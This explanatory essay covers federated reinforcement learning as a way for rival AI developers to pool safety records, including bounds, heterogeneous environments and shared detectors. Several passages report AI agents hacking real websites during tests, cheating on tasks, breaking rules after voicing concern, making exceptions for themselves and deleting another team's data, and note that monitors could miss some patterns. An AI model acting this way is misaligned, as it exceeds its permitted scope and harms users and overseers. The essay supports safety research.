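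Leaving out constants and logarithms, Woo and colleagues proved that FedLCB-Q needs

H^7 · S · C*_avg / (K · ε²)

samples per developer. Here ε is the permitted shortfall in total reward compared with the best policy, out of a possible H. The speedup is again linear, and no single developer needs good records of its own.

Even a learner with all the records pooled needs at least H^4 · S · C*_avg / (K · ε²) steps from each developer. The guarantee exceeds this lower bound by a factor of H³, which is 1,000 for ten-step episodes and a million for hundred-step ones. With six developers, 1,000 situations, H = 100, C*_avg = 1 and a permitted shortfall of 10, the guarantee requires about 170 trillion steps from each developer, and the lower bound is about 170 million. Neither figure includes constant factors, but incidents that unfold over hundreds of turns are clearly a hard case for this theory.

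The guarantee also doesn't prove that a small pool learns faster. A comparable method for one developer needs H^6 · S · C*/ε², where C* measures that developer's own coverage. If the coverage is equally good and H is 10, a pool needs more than ten members for its guarantee to be better. Six companies could be more certain of gaining coverage that none of them has alone.

FedLCB-Q needs about H exchanges, up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode. This number hardly depends on how many developers or situations there are. The developers first exchange updates after H episodes, while their estimates are still rough, and then make each interval 1 + 2/H times as long as the last. With ten-step episodes, a million episodes take fewer than 60 exchanges, few enough that companies could review each update before sending it.

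### When averaging makes policies worse

These results are purely theoretical and apply to tabular problems. The closest experiments use neural networks that control simulated robots. Rengarajan, Ragothaman and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Ensemble-Directed Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten clients 5,000 recorded steps each from a one-legged hopping robot. Five clients had records from a fully trained controller, and the other five had records from a partly trained one that performed about a third as well. Neither the clients nor the aggregator had information about which controller had produced which records. When the aggregator averaged the clients' networks, the common policy did worse than the policies that clients learned alone. Training on the merged records also gave poor results, so federation was not the only cause.

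This seems to contradict the theory, in which poor records do no harm. When values are stored in a table, a record of a bad response is useful because it shows that the response has a low value. TD3-BC, the learning method in this experiment, is pessimistic in a different way. It keeps the new policy close to the recorded behavior, so records of poor behavior pull the policy toward poor behavior.

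The remedy proposed by Rengarajan and colleagues, FEDORA, weights clients by how good their policies seem to be. Each client estimates the value J of its own policy, and its weight is proportional to its number of records times e^(βJ). With the β of 0.1 they used, a client whose estimate is 30 points higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight for the same number of records. Clients also adopt the common value estimate where it is higher than their own, stay close to the common policy, and rely less on their own records when these don't help. In a larger test, reported in an appendix, with 50 clients and 20 of them in each round, the weights of clients with mediocre records fell to 0 and those of clients with expert records rose to about 0.1. FEDORA beat the other federated methods and did at least as well as training on merged records. Removing the quality weights lowered its performance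 more than removing any other component.

Later results suggest that how each member learns matters at least as much as the weights. *FOVA* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on 16 sets of robot records. Plain averaging with TD3-BC had a mean score of 282, and FEDORA scored 2,233. But plain averaging scored 2,304 when the clients used a different pessimistic method, which lowers the value of unrecorded responses. FOVA itself scored 3,853, and it also averages the clients equally. Each client compares its own policy, the recorded behavior and the common policy in each situation, and learns from whichever has the highest estimated value. In separate tests where half of the clients had poor records, existing methods lost about 40% of their performance, and FOVA outperformed them by 12% to 56%.

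FEDORA's weights could be counterproductive in a safety pool. A company that had met many hard cases would have low estimated values, so its weight could fall to nearly zero, even though its rivals lack its records of those cases. The robot experiments did not include this problem, because all clients were learning the same task and differed only in how well their recorded controllers performed it. Visit counts are a safer basis for weights when the aim is to learn about rare hazards.

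### What a clean record proves

Developers that have seen no incidents of a hazard may still want to know how common it could be. If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate upper limit on p with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a developer that sees no incidents in 1 million relevant cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 per million.

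If four developers each have such a record, they have 4 million clean cases between them, and the bound drops to 0.75 per million. Each only has to share two numbers, its cases and its incidents, so they don't need federated learning for this. But the new bound applies to each developer only if all four have the same incident rate. Otherwise it applies only to their average. If one developer had a rate of 3 per million and the others 0, they would still have a 5% chance of 4 million clean cases. Rates do differ between models, so a developer that joins the pool cannot simply replace its own bound of 3 per million with 0.75. Drug-safety specialists face the same issue with groups of patients, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they apply the rule separately to age and gender groups.

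A bound on a hazard's rate should count only runs in which the hazard could have occurred. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and its second covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Finding no incidents would have put an upper bound on the rate of about 1 in 47,000 in the first search and 1 in 160 million in the second. The second figure would be meaningless for this hazard if most of those transcripts came from settings where a model could not reach an outside system.

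A clean record also doesn't prove that nothing happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection was before interpreting a count of zero. If a search finds only half of the incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate doubles, to 6 per million for a million cases. Anthropic would have reported no incidents of this kind until late July 2026, although the first had occurred in January, and its first search missed that one. Slow disclosure can also make a record look clean. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told four developers in late July, but they went public separately, and Google was last. A pool that relied on public reports would have listed Google as clean in August.

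### Hazards that nobody has met

If no developer has met a hazard, its average coverage is zero, and pooling adds no knowledge of it. Pessimism then leads to caution at most. The common table has a value of 0 for every response to the new situation, so it can't be used to choose between responses or identify the danger.

Even the caution depends on recognizing that the situation is new. Claude Mythos 5 had many signs that it was on the real internet, but it kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. A system that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one will apply the small penalty for a cell with thousands of records. This cannot happen in a table, where every situation has its own label, but a language model has to judge from text whether it has seen something similar before.

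Rival developers can share a gap. Irregular traced its customers' 2026 incidents to a single issue. OpenAI's models hacked a real website because it had the same name as the exercise's made-up target, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company for the same reason, so the two developers may well have run the same exercise. If so, their records are closer to repeated observations of one test than to independent evidence. Developers who pool their records may not know how far their tests overlap. Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients, as Martin reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026).

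The models also tend to err together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If K forecasters have errors of equal size with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts helps as much as averaging those of K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers many more models and reports that the more accurate ones share more errors, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

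Forecasts and test questions differ from safety incidents, but developers increasingly use models to find those incidents. In Anthropic's wider search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. If rivals' models overlook the same kinds of evidence, the same incidents will be missing from all their logs, and the pooled count will be misleadingly low.

Developers who use the same tests are more likely to all miss the same hazard. Suppose any one set of tests has a 20% chance of missing a certain hazard. If four developers use independent sets, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. If all four use the same set, the chance is 20%, however many more developers join and use that set. If only one of the four switches to an independent set, the chance falls to 4%. Adding one member with independent tests therefore does more to help a pool find unknown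 hazards than adding any number of members with the same tests.

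## When developers face different problems rather than different parts of one

The guarantees described so far assume that all developers face the same problem. If they face different ones, averaging their estimates can leave the shared table wrong for everyone. Frequent exchange limits the error, and some methods avoid much of it by letting each developer keep part of the model to itself. Developers may also disagree about what counts as harm, which no averaging rule can settle.

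### Uneven coverage and differing environments

Suppose criminals use one developer's chatbot to write fake invoices and another's to write romance scams. Each developer has records of only one kind of scam, but a fake invoice does the same harm whichever chatbot wrote it. When coverage is uneven in this way, pooling helps both developers.

Now suppose both chatbots receive the same request for a fake invoice, and both developers have added the same instruction to refuse. One model refuses, but the other writes the invoice once the user claims to need it for a training course. The environments differ here because the same safeguard against the same request has different results. More records would not make the two developers' estimates agree, since each is correct for its developer's own model.

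Which case applies can depend on what the pool is used for. If it is used to teach models how to act, the model's behavior is the response, and the consequences occur in a world that all developers share. For example, a deleted file is gone whichever model deleted it. If the pool is used to learn which safeguards work, the safeguard is the response, and the model is part of the environment.

Developers' records of what attackers attempt differ mostly because of uneven coverage, but whether an attempt succeeds depends on the target model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security startup Gray Swan, includes a November 2026 red-teaming competition with 24 models. Attackers got past the most resistant model in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%.

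A model's own failures depend even more on which model it is. Gray Swan also measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using the same 25 scenarios for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Each variant of a scenario ran five times, giving at least 125 runs per model, too many for luck to explain the difference. Two newer Google models cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Even a single company's old records may therefore come from a different environment than the one it faces after its next release.

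Other tests show a smaller spread. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, as 茄子 (2026) reported in *最新安全评估报告*. Their approaches differed, however. GPT-5.6 Sol voiced concern about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged the rules and made exceptions for itself, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A monitor that looks for voiced concern might catch the first pattern and miss the second.

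Only some countermeasures transfer reliably between developers. Cutting a test off from the internet works for any model, so a developer can rely on a rival's experience with it. The effect of instructions is less predictable. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions lowered the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when given instructions not to. The total of 1,518 runs works out to one run per model, exercise and set of instructions. Each model's rate under a given set of instructions therefore rests on only 23 runs, and some of the four increases may be due to chance.

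### Measuring how far environments differ

Wang, Yang and Su (2024), in *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments*, worked out how such differences affect the speedup. Let P_k(s′ | s, a) be the probability that response a in situation s leads to situation s′ for developer k, and let P_avg be the average of these probabilities over all K developers. Their measure of the difference is

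κ = the largest value of |P_k(s′ | s, a) − P_avg(s′ | s, a)| over all developers, cells and next situations

κ measures how much outcomes in the same cell differ between developers, while the heterogeneity factor C_het measures how much their frequency of visits to it differs. κ is 0 when all environments are identical. If a safeguard works 50% of the time on average but 60% for one developer, κ is at least 0.1.

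The cheating rates give a rough idea of realistic values of κ. Here, the response is "assign the task without extra safeguards" and the next situation is "the agent cheated". In a pool of two developers, one with GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% and one with Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%, the average is 4.4% and κ is at least 0.036. Replacing Neon with Gemini 3.8 Flash raises this lower limit to 0.31. These are lower limits because each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, and the models may differ more in some of them.

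### How long developers can train apart

Differences between developers' environments cause most of their harm between exchanges. Suppose a pool of developers faces two possible situations. For half of the developers the situation never changes, and for the other half it switches at every step. In the average environment, each situation is equally likely to come next. If the developers exchange updates after every step, averaging those updates reproduces the average environment exactly. But if they go two steps without exchanging, every developer ends up back in its starting situation, either because nothing changed or because the situation switched twice. In their averaged experience, two steps always lead back to the start, whereas in the average environment they do so only half the time.

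Wang and colleagues' bound on the error in the common table, like Khodadadian and colleagues' bound, has three parts, which are due to the starting table, chance and drift between exchanges. The part due to chance is proportional to √(η/K), where η is again the learning rate. The part due to drift now depends on κ and is proportional to η · κ · (τ − 1), so it disappears if the developers exchange after every step or face identical environments. Extra members reduce the part due to chance but not the part due to drift.

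To keep the total error below ε, the learning rate has to satisfy two limits. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the part due to chance requires η to be no more than about K · ε² · (1 − γ)^4, and the part due to κ requires it to be no more than about ε · (1 − γ)² / (κ · τ). The speedup is linear as long as chance sets the stricter limit, which is the case while

K · (τ − 1) is below about 1 / (κ · ε · (1 − γ)²)

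For four developers with κ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 10,000, so each can take about 2,500 local steps between exchanges. With 20 developers the limit falls to 500, so a larger pool must exchange more often to keep its larger speedup.

Below the threshold, the number of steps each developer needs grows as 1/(K · (1 − γ)^5 · ε²), which is 2.5 million in the example. That makes 1,000 exchanges at 2,500 steps each. Above the threshold, the number of steps grows as

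κ · τ / ((1 − γ)³ · ε)

K no longer appears in the formula, so adding members does not further reduce the training each developer needs. The developers still need about 1,000 exchanges, and training longer between exchanges only uses more data. With 10,000 local steps between exchanges, each of the four would need 10 million steps, about what the same formula gives for one developer alone. The theorem's constants are large, so these figures show proportions rather than actual quantities.

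Some of this slowdown is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues proved that, for any even number of developers, there are environments in which the error cannot fall faster than the order of τ/((1 − γ)T) once T is large enough. The proof uses the two-situation example above with at least two local steps and a constant learning rate, so it does not cover learning rates that decline over time. In that example κ is 0.5, and real developers may differ less.

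The analysis assumes that every developer samples every cell at every step, so it does not address pools where coverage is also uneven. Importance averaging could make matters worse in such a pool. If only one developer has met a hazard, its estimate dominates the common entry, and the others adopt a value that may be true only of that developer's model.

### An error that falls and then rises

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, 20 simulated agents each learned in a different random maze of 25 squares. The error started near 100, about the largest possible. With constant learning rates between 0.05 and 0.9, it fell quickly, then climbed and leveled off. It did not rebound sharply when all the mazes were the same. Longer intervals between exchanges left a larger final error.

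A learning rate of about 0.007 avoided the rebound but was slow, with an error of about 24 after 20,000 steps. Training at 0.05 for the first 5,550 steps and then switching to the lower rate gave the best result, an error of about 2.8. This requires knowing when the error is about to start rising, and the researchers left estimating that point for later work. They could plot the error because they had built the mazes and knew the correct values. A pool of AI developers would not know the correct values, so it could miss the rebound unless each member kept testing the common table on its own cases.

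### The average developer who does not exist

Even with perfect data and an exchange after every step, the pool learns the right answer for the average environment, which may not match any participant's own. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2022) calls this average the "imaginary environment" and proves that federated Q-learning with equal averaging converges to the best policy for it.

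That policy can be poor even on average. Suppose one developer's model always obeys a written warning and another's always ignores it. The developers can either issue up to two warnings or use a filter that works 60% of the time for both models.

| Safeguard | Obedient model | Unresponsive model | Real average | Average environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two warnings | 100% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
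| Filter | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A model that ignores one warning will ignore a second too. But in the average environment, each warning has a separate 50% chance of working, so two warnings seem to succeed 75% of the time. The pool would choose the warnings over the filter, even though the filter works better on average, and the developer with the unresponsive model would have no protection.

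Jin and colleagues showed that a policy's value in the average environment differs from its average value across the developers' real environments by at most γκ₁/(1 − γ)², where κ₁ is a stricter measure that adds up the differences over all developers and next situations. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, κ₁ would be at least 0.144, so with γ = 0.9 the bound would be at least about 13. Values cannot exceed 10 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound rules nothing out, even for two models that rarely cheat.

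When a pool aims directly for the best real average, the best common policy can depend on which situations developers start from, as Jin and colleagues proved, so companies with different customers might need different common policies. The best common policy may also have to be random or change over time, according to *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2025). For example, if half the models respond only to instruction A and half only to instruction B, repeating A never reaches the second half, but trying A and then B reaches them all. In a single environment, by contrast, some fixed rule without randomness is always among the best.

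Labbi and colleagues also proved that a federated method can get close to the best average value with a linear speedup, leaving a gap that depends on how much the environments differ. Their guarantee applies to policies stored in tables. The theory for neural networks is still largely missing, as *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

### Momentum and robust policies

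Momentum reduces the drift between exchanges. In a policy-gradient method, a system improves its policy directly, in small steps toward higher reward. *Momentum for the Win* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) has each developer combine its own direction of improvement with the direction the whole pool took in the previous round. This keeps a developer from moving too far toward a policy that suits only its own environment.

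However much the environments differ, the method reaches a stationary point of average performance, with a linear speedup. At a stationary point, no very small change to the policy noticeably improves the average. This is weaker than finding the policy with the best average performance. Under certain conditions, a stationary point for a single environment is also the best policy for it, but Wang and colleagues note that this need not hold for an average of several environments.

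The proof assumes that the policy changes smoothly with its parameters and that random variation in the estimates is bounded. The method also needs a new run under the current policy for every local step, so it could work in a sandbox but not with a fixed log of past incidents.

The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. On randomly generated problems, momentum earned an average reward of about 8.0 and plain averaging about 6.9. Neither score changed by more than about 0.03 between identical environments and the most varied ones. Momentum clearly helped, but the differences between environments barely reduced plain averaging's reward, so there was little loss for momentum to correct.

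The average can also be good when one member does badly. *Federated Reinforcement Learning in Heterogeneous Environments* (Hwang and Hong, 2025) replaces the average with an objective that rewards robust performance across all the environments and plausible variations on them. This would suit a pool whose members want one safeguard that works tolerably for everyone. In the example with the warnings, they would choose the filter.

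### Sharing one part and keeping another

Developers could jointly learn what their problems have in common and each adapt the rest themselves, so they may not need a common policy. In an early version of this approach, Jin and colleagues had each participant keep a small private layer describing its own environment and share the rest of the network.

A more recent method, by Wang, Yang and Su (2026), in *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training*, separates the two parts mathematically. The method is a form of actor-critic learning, in which one component (the actor) chooses responses and another (the critic) estimates their value. Each situation s has a known list of d features, φ(s), and developer k's critic estimates the situation's value as

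V_k(s) = φ(s) · B · ω_k

All developers share the matrix B, which condenses the d features into a smaller set of r features. The r weights in ω_k belong to developer k alone. After each round, the aggregator averages the developers' versions of B, while each developer keeps its own weights and policy. Developers in a pool might learn together that a model's access to passwords and the vagueness of its instructions matter, while each learns separately how much they matter for its own model.

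The theory assumes that such a B exists and fits every developer exactly, though the researchers expect the analysis to extend to an approximate fit. The developers' problems must also differ enough to reveal all r dimensions, so r cannot exceed the number of developers. With six developers, at most six numbers would have to capture every difference between their value estimates. Every developer's policy must explore enough, and the actor needs a simulator that can restart.

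Under these assumptions, Wang and colleagues proved that the error shrinks as 1/√(TK), where T is the number of rounds and K is the number of developers. They call this a linear speedup, but their proof sets the length of each round at K² steps. Four developers need a quarter of the rounds that one would need, but each round is 16 times as long, so each developer needs four times as much data. The proof therefore guarantees fewer exchanges, but not that developers will need less data.

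The experiment is more encouraging. Six simulated one-legged robots had the same body, but the same command could move a different joint in each, much as one safeguard can affect two models differently. Wang and colleagues used a neural network with shared lower layers and separate output layers for each robot. After 400,000 steps per robot, this personalized method scored 2.63 times as high as training each robot alone and 3.78 times as high as plain averaging, which did about 30% worse than training alone. When the robots formed two groups of three with the same controls, plain averaging did about 46% better than training alone, though the personalized method still scored higher. Averaging can thus help when members fall into a few groups with similar problems and hurt when each member is different.

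The shared layers also helped a newcomer. A robot with standard controls used them unchanged and trained only its output layers, about 1.5% of the network. It scored 1,328, compared with 245 for a robot trained from scratch. A developer that joins a pool late might benefit in the same way, although these results come from one kind of simulated robot and three repetitions.

Personal methods have limits too. For simpler control problems, *Model-Free Learning with Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Toso and colleagues, 2026) proves that each participant learns its own best policy faster in proportion to the number of participants, but the proof requires their systems to be similar.

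### When developers disagree about harm

Developers can agree on what happened and still score it differently. AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or breaks an explicit rule. Gray Swan's test, as Faisal describes it, also covers reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. This run might get full marks from a developer that scores only broken rules and none from one that scores damage to others.

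In the theory's terms, these developers have the same environment but different rewards. *Towards Fast Rates for Federated and Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in this case, agents can maximize the average of their rewards faster together than alone. That is a sensible goal for a company whose systems have different tasks. Among rivals with different standards of harm, however, averaging would settle a disagreement about values by calculation, and the result might be one that none of them accepts.

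The result can also depend on which developer has the most traffic. Suppose four developers pool their estimates for answering a borderline question about breaking passwords, and only the immediate reward matters. Three score an answer as 1, the fourth scores it as 0, and all four score a refusal as 0.5. If they see the question equally often, the value of answering settles at 0.75, so the common policy is to answer.

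Suppose now that the fourth developer sees the question 50 times between exchanges and the others see it 10 times each, with a learning rate of 0.05. Under equal averaging, the value of answering settles at 0.57, because the fourth developer's estimate moves further from the common one in each round. Under importance averaging, it settles at 0.14 and the common policy is to refuse, even though no developer has changed its judgment. The weights that protect rare experience also give the busiest developer most of the influence over what counts as harm.

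More data cannot resolve such a disagreement. The developers could first agree on a definition, or use a personalized method in which each keeps its own reward. They could also build separate tables for narrower outcomes, such as whether a model entered an outside system or destroyed someone's data, and let each developer choose its own weights for them. This works exactly for evaluating a fixed safeguard, because the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their separate values, but it does not work for finding the best safeguard, because the best response for each outcome separately may not be the best for the combination.

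## From tables to language models: what can be combined, and what tests found

A neural network stores everything it learns in shared parameters, so an aggregator cannot weight participants' contributions separately for each situation, as it can with a table. Even so, in tests where many participants knew each kind of task, repeatedly averaging their models with equal weights trained small language-model agents about as well as pooling the data. When only one participant had the relevant knowledge, plain averaging lost most of it, while separately trained modules kept most of it. All these tests used small models and simulated participants, so they are weak evidence about large rival companies.

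### Why importance averaging does not carry over

Each cell of a Q-table holds its own estimate. Importance averaging, which gives more weight to the developers that have visited a cell most, can therefore rely on one developer for one cell and on another for the next. A neural network, however, computes all its estimates from the same parameters, so a change that corrects one estimate also changes others.

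Even a model with three parameters has this problem. Suppose two developers want a model that scores harmful requests as 1 and harmless ones as 0 by adding up one parameter for each feature it finds. Request X mentions a password and a stranger's account, and should score 1. Request Y mentions a password and the user's own account, and should score 0. All parameters start at 0. The first developer has seen only X. Ordinary training divides the correction equally between X's two features, so the parameters for "password" and "stranger's account" both become 0.5. The second developer has seen only Y, which its model already scores correctly, so its parameters stay at 0.

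| | Request X (should be 1) | Request Y (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First developer's model | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second developer's model | 0 | 0 |
| Equal average | 0.5 | 0.25 |

No choice of weights fixes this, even with a separate weight for each parameter. The average scores X correctly only if both of the first developer's parameters get full weight, and then it scores Y as 0.5. With a table, the aggregator would take X's entry from the first developer and Y's from the second, and both would be right.

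Repeating the exchange does help. If both developers keep training from the common model and averaging the results, the errors soon shrink by about a quarter per round. After ten rounds, both scores are within 0.03 of the correct values. This works because some set of parameters fits both requests, and many small corrections lead toward it. Developers that train apart for a long time and merge once do not get this benefit.

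Rival companies could not average their main models anyway, since these differ in design and are secret. They could combine something else instead.

| What the companies combine | What leaves each company | What they need in common |
|---|---|---|
| A small detector | Its parameters, after every round | The detector's design and starting point |
| Answers to agreed situations | The probability of each response | A list of situations and responses |
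| Successful responses | The text of the response | The same problems and a way to check success |
| Separately trained modules | One finished module | A public base model |

### Averaging language-model agents

In *Federated Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which all participants train copies of the same language model. Their agents did household tasks in a text simulation, such as cleaning an object and putting it away, and shopped in a simulated online store with 1.1 million products. The researchers simulated 100 clients with 100 tasks each, with some tasks shared between clients. In each of 70 rounds, they picked two clients at random, had each train for three epochs (64 sampled tasks per epoch), and averaged the two resulting models with equal weight. For comparison, they also trained one model on all the tasks and three models, each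 on a single client's tasks.

The largest model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, has 7 billion parameters. Its success rates were:

| Training | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Three single clients | 35.7% to 42.1% | 33.6% to 49.2% |
| Federated | 75.5% | 68.9% |
| All tasks pooled | 73.3% | 64.7% |

With three smaller models, federated training also beat pooled training or came within a point of it. This does not mean that dividing the data helps, because the federated runs seem to have used more training. Two clients trained in every round, for an apparent total of 420 epochs, against 210 for the pooled runs. The 2.2-point lead on household tasks is also smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

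The single-client figures are less reliable. One client has an overall household score of 42.1%, but it scored 38% or less on five of the six task types and 45% on the sixth. For the overall score to be correct, the sixth type would have to make up more than half of the test, and another client's scores rule that out unless the test changed between clients. The gap to 75.5% is so wide that an error of a few points would not matter.

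The advantage over single clients did not shrink with model size. It averaged about 28 points for the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and 37 for the largest. But each single client had only 100 tasks. A large AI developer has plenty of data on common situations, so it would gain less from the pool there and would need it mainly for rare hazards.

The experiment provides little evidence about rare hazards. Each of its 70 rounds drew two of 100 clients at random, so any given client had a 24% chance of never taking part. The common model still did well without about a quarter of the clients because others had similar tasks. In a pool of six companies, a missing member could be the only one with records of a hazard.

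Chen and colleagues also varied how much the clients differed, using only the smallest model. Their "coverage heterogeneity" means that clients have different numbers of tasks drawn from the same mix, so it does not test what happens when developers see different parts of a problem. Varying the number of tasks per client had little effect on success, which is unsurprising because giving every client 100, 500 or 1,000 tasks had also made almost no difference.

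Their "preference heterogeneity" is closer to uneven coverage. One client might get mostly kitchen tasks and another mostly bedroom tasks, or one might search for electronics and another for clothes. Even at the strongest level of heterogeneity, success rates generally reached 50% to 60% by the end of training, much as they did with similar clients. Equal averaging can therefore work despite some specialization.

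That test was still mild, because the researchers added random noise to the logarithm of each task type's share and rescaled the results, so no client's chance of drawing a type fell to zero. If the strongest setting, 0.9, is the standard deviation of the noise, a typical increase multiplied a type's weight by about 2.5. By comparison, when one of 100 developers has all the experience of a hazard, its share is 100 times the average. The test also had only six types of household task for 100 clients, so many clients would have known each type.

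In a third variation, some clients had mostly tasks that a pretrained model could already solve, and others had mostly tasks it could not. This also made little difference. Chen and colleagues present all three results as learning curves, without a table of final scores, so a loss of a few points could be hard to see.

On household tasks, averaging two clients per round worked better than using one or four, so the linear speedup that the theory predicts with more clients did not appear. With the total number of epochs fixed, training for five epochs between exchanges gave better results than training for one, and required only 42 exchanges. Companies could manage that many, although longer gaps between exchanges might do more damage if their environments differed.

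### A small detector that rivals could share

A detector would be easier for rivals to share than an agent, because it need not contain any part of their main models. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* introduces a detector called FGLGuard, which monitors teams of AI agents. It treats each team as a network of agents linked by message channels, and gives every agent a risk score based on its own messages and those of its neighbors. The detector has about 500,000 parameters and takes about 50 milliseconds per check on an ordinary processor. A real pool could use a detector just as small, so its size is no reason to doubt the results.

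In the test most relevant to uneven coverage, the researchers simulated eight operators, two in each of four domains. Each domain was a separate collection of agent records. They scored the detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen unsafe record above a randomly chosen safe one.

| Domain | Federated, domains weighted equally | Federated, weighted by size | Records pooled |
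|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks on tool use | 0.998 | Not given | 0.998 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.673 | 0.704 | 0.662 |
| R-Judge | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.798 |
| AgentDojo | 0.589 | 0.519 | 0.619 |

Detectors trained on one domain did poorly on the others, with average scores of 0.537 to 0.573, so a company could not rely on a rival's finished detector. The federated detector worked about as well as one trained on everyone's records.

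However, only two of the four domains are very useful for evaluating federation. The synthetic domain is too easy, since every detector trained on labeled examples scored at least 0.998. AgentDojo is too hard, since even the pooled detector did poorly. In the other two domains, federated and pooled scores differed by at most 0.011.

The comparison also lacks a detector trained and tested on one domain's share of the same records, so it doesn't show how much a member gains on its own problems. Another experiment suggests that the gain may be small. When operators each trained a detector alone on about 400 Agent-SafetyBench records, the detectors' average score on that domain was 0.666. The four-domain detector scored 0.673 after training on 250 records from that domain and 400 from the others. The theory also predicts a small gain for a developer that is the only one to have met a hazard.

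The weights the aggregator gave the domains seemed to matter a good deal. Giving each domain a quarter of the total weight, instead of weighting by size, raised the scores on the two small domains by 0.084 and 0.070 and lowered the score on the largest by 0.031. Like importance averaging, equal weighting keeps a participant with large logs from outweighing the rest. It is much cruder, because each domain has the same influence on every parameter, regardless of how well its data covers the case at hand.

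The reported set-up does not explain this effect. The researchers measured size in nodes, where a node is one agent in one record. According to an appendix, every domain had exactly 1,000 nodes, so weighting by size should have been the same as weighting equally. A pool should repeat the comparison before relying on the result.

Federation did much worse in a test where two of four operators had only safe records and the other two only unsafe ones. Operators working alone scored 0.509, which is close to guessing, and standard federated averaging scored 0.522. FGLGuard's version scored 0.578 because it penalizes each operator for moving far from the common model. Detectors trained on pooled records scored about 0.70, so FGLGuard's version kept only about two fifths of their advantage over guessing.

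A model trained only on safe records, or only on unsafe ones, can reduce its training error by giving every record the same label. It doesn't have to learn what separates safe records from unsafe ones, so averaging such models captures little of that difference. A company that has never had an incident could therefore contribute little to a detector unless it also trained on unsafe examples from a shared test set. In the four-domain test, by contrast, every domain had both safe and unsafe records.

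Different models may need different detectors. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B instead of GPT-5-nano behind the agents, FGLGuard's score on Agent-SafetyBench fell from 0.726 to 0.637. They attribute the drop to the smaller model's shorter and noisier messages. Rival developers would have to mix records from different models, which the researchers did not do.

The labels are also uncertain. An automated judge labeled the Agent-SafetyBench records as safe or unsafe, and GPT-5 reviewed some of its decisions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.38 to 0.43, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If two judges disagree this often on one collection, rival companies would need common labeling rules before training.

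A live test on AgentDojo was more encouraging. The researchers trained detectors on records from that domain and let them block or revise the agents' answers. Attacks succeeded 40.1% of the time without a detector, 31.7% on average with operators' separate detectors, 26.2% with a pooled detector, and 23.0% with the federated one. But a detector trained on other domains never blocked anything, so a member needs some records of its own from the setting it wants to protect.

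### Exchanging answers instead of parameters

Systems of different designs can still answer the same questions. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *FedHPD*, use this to train unlike systems together without revealing how any of them works. The participants first receive a public list of situations. After every d rounds of separate training, each one reports how likely it is to choose each response in each situation. The aggregator averages these probabilities equally, and each participant adjusts its own policy toward the average. Participant k's goal is then

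J_k − λ · D(P_k, P_avg)

where J_k is its expected reward, P_k its own probabilities and P_avg the average ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets the strength of the pull toward the average.

Equal averaging again disadvantages a participant with rare experience. Suppose three developers' systems stop and ask a person with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.4, and the systems' divergences from it are 0.55, 0.09 and 0.23. The system at 0.9 therefore receives the largest penalty, even if its developer is the only one that has encountered the hazard.

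But an agreed list of situations is in effect a small table, so the aggregator could again weight the answers to each situation by experience. Jiang and colleagues do not weight answers this way, though they suggest weighting participants by the quality of their policies when some have learned much more than others. A safety pool could use experience counts instead if its members were willing to reveal them.

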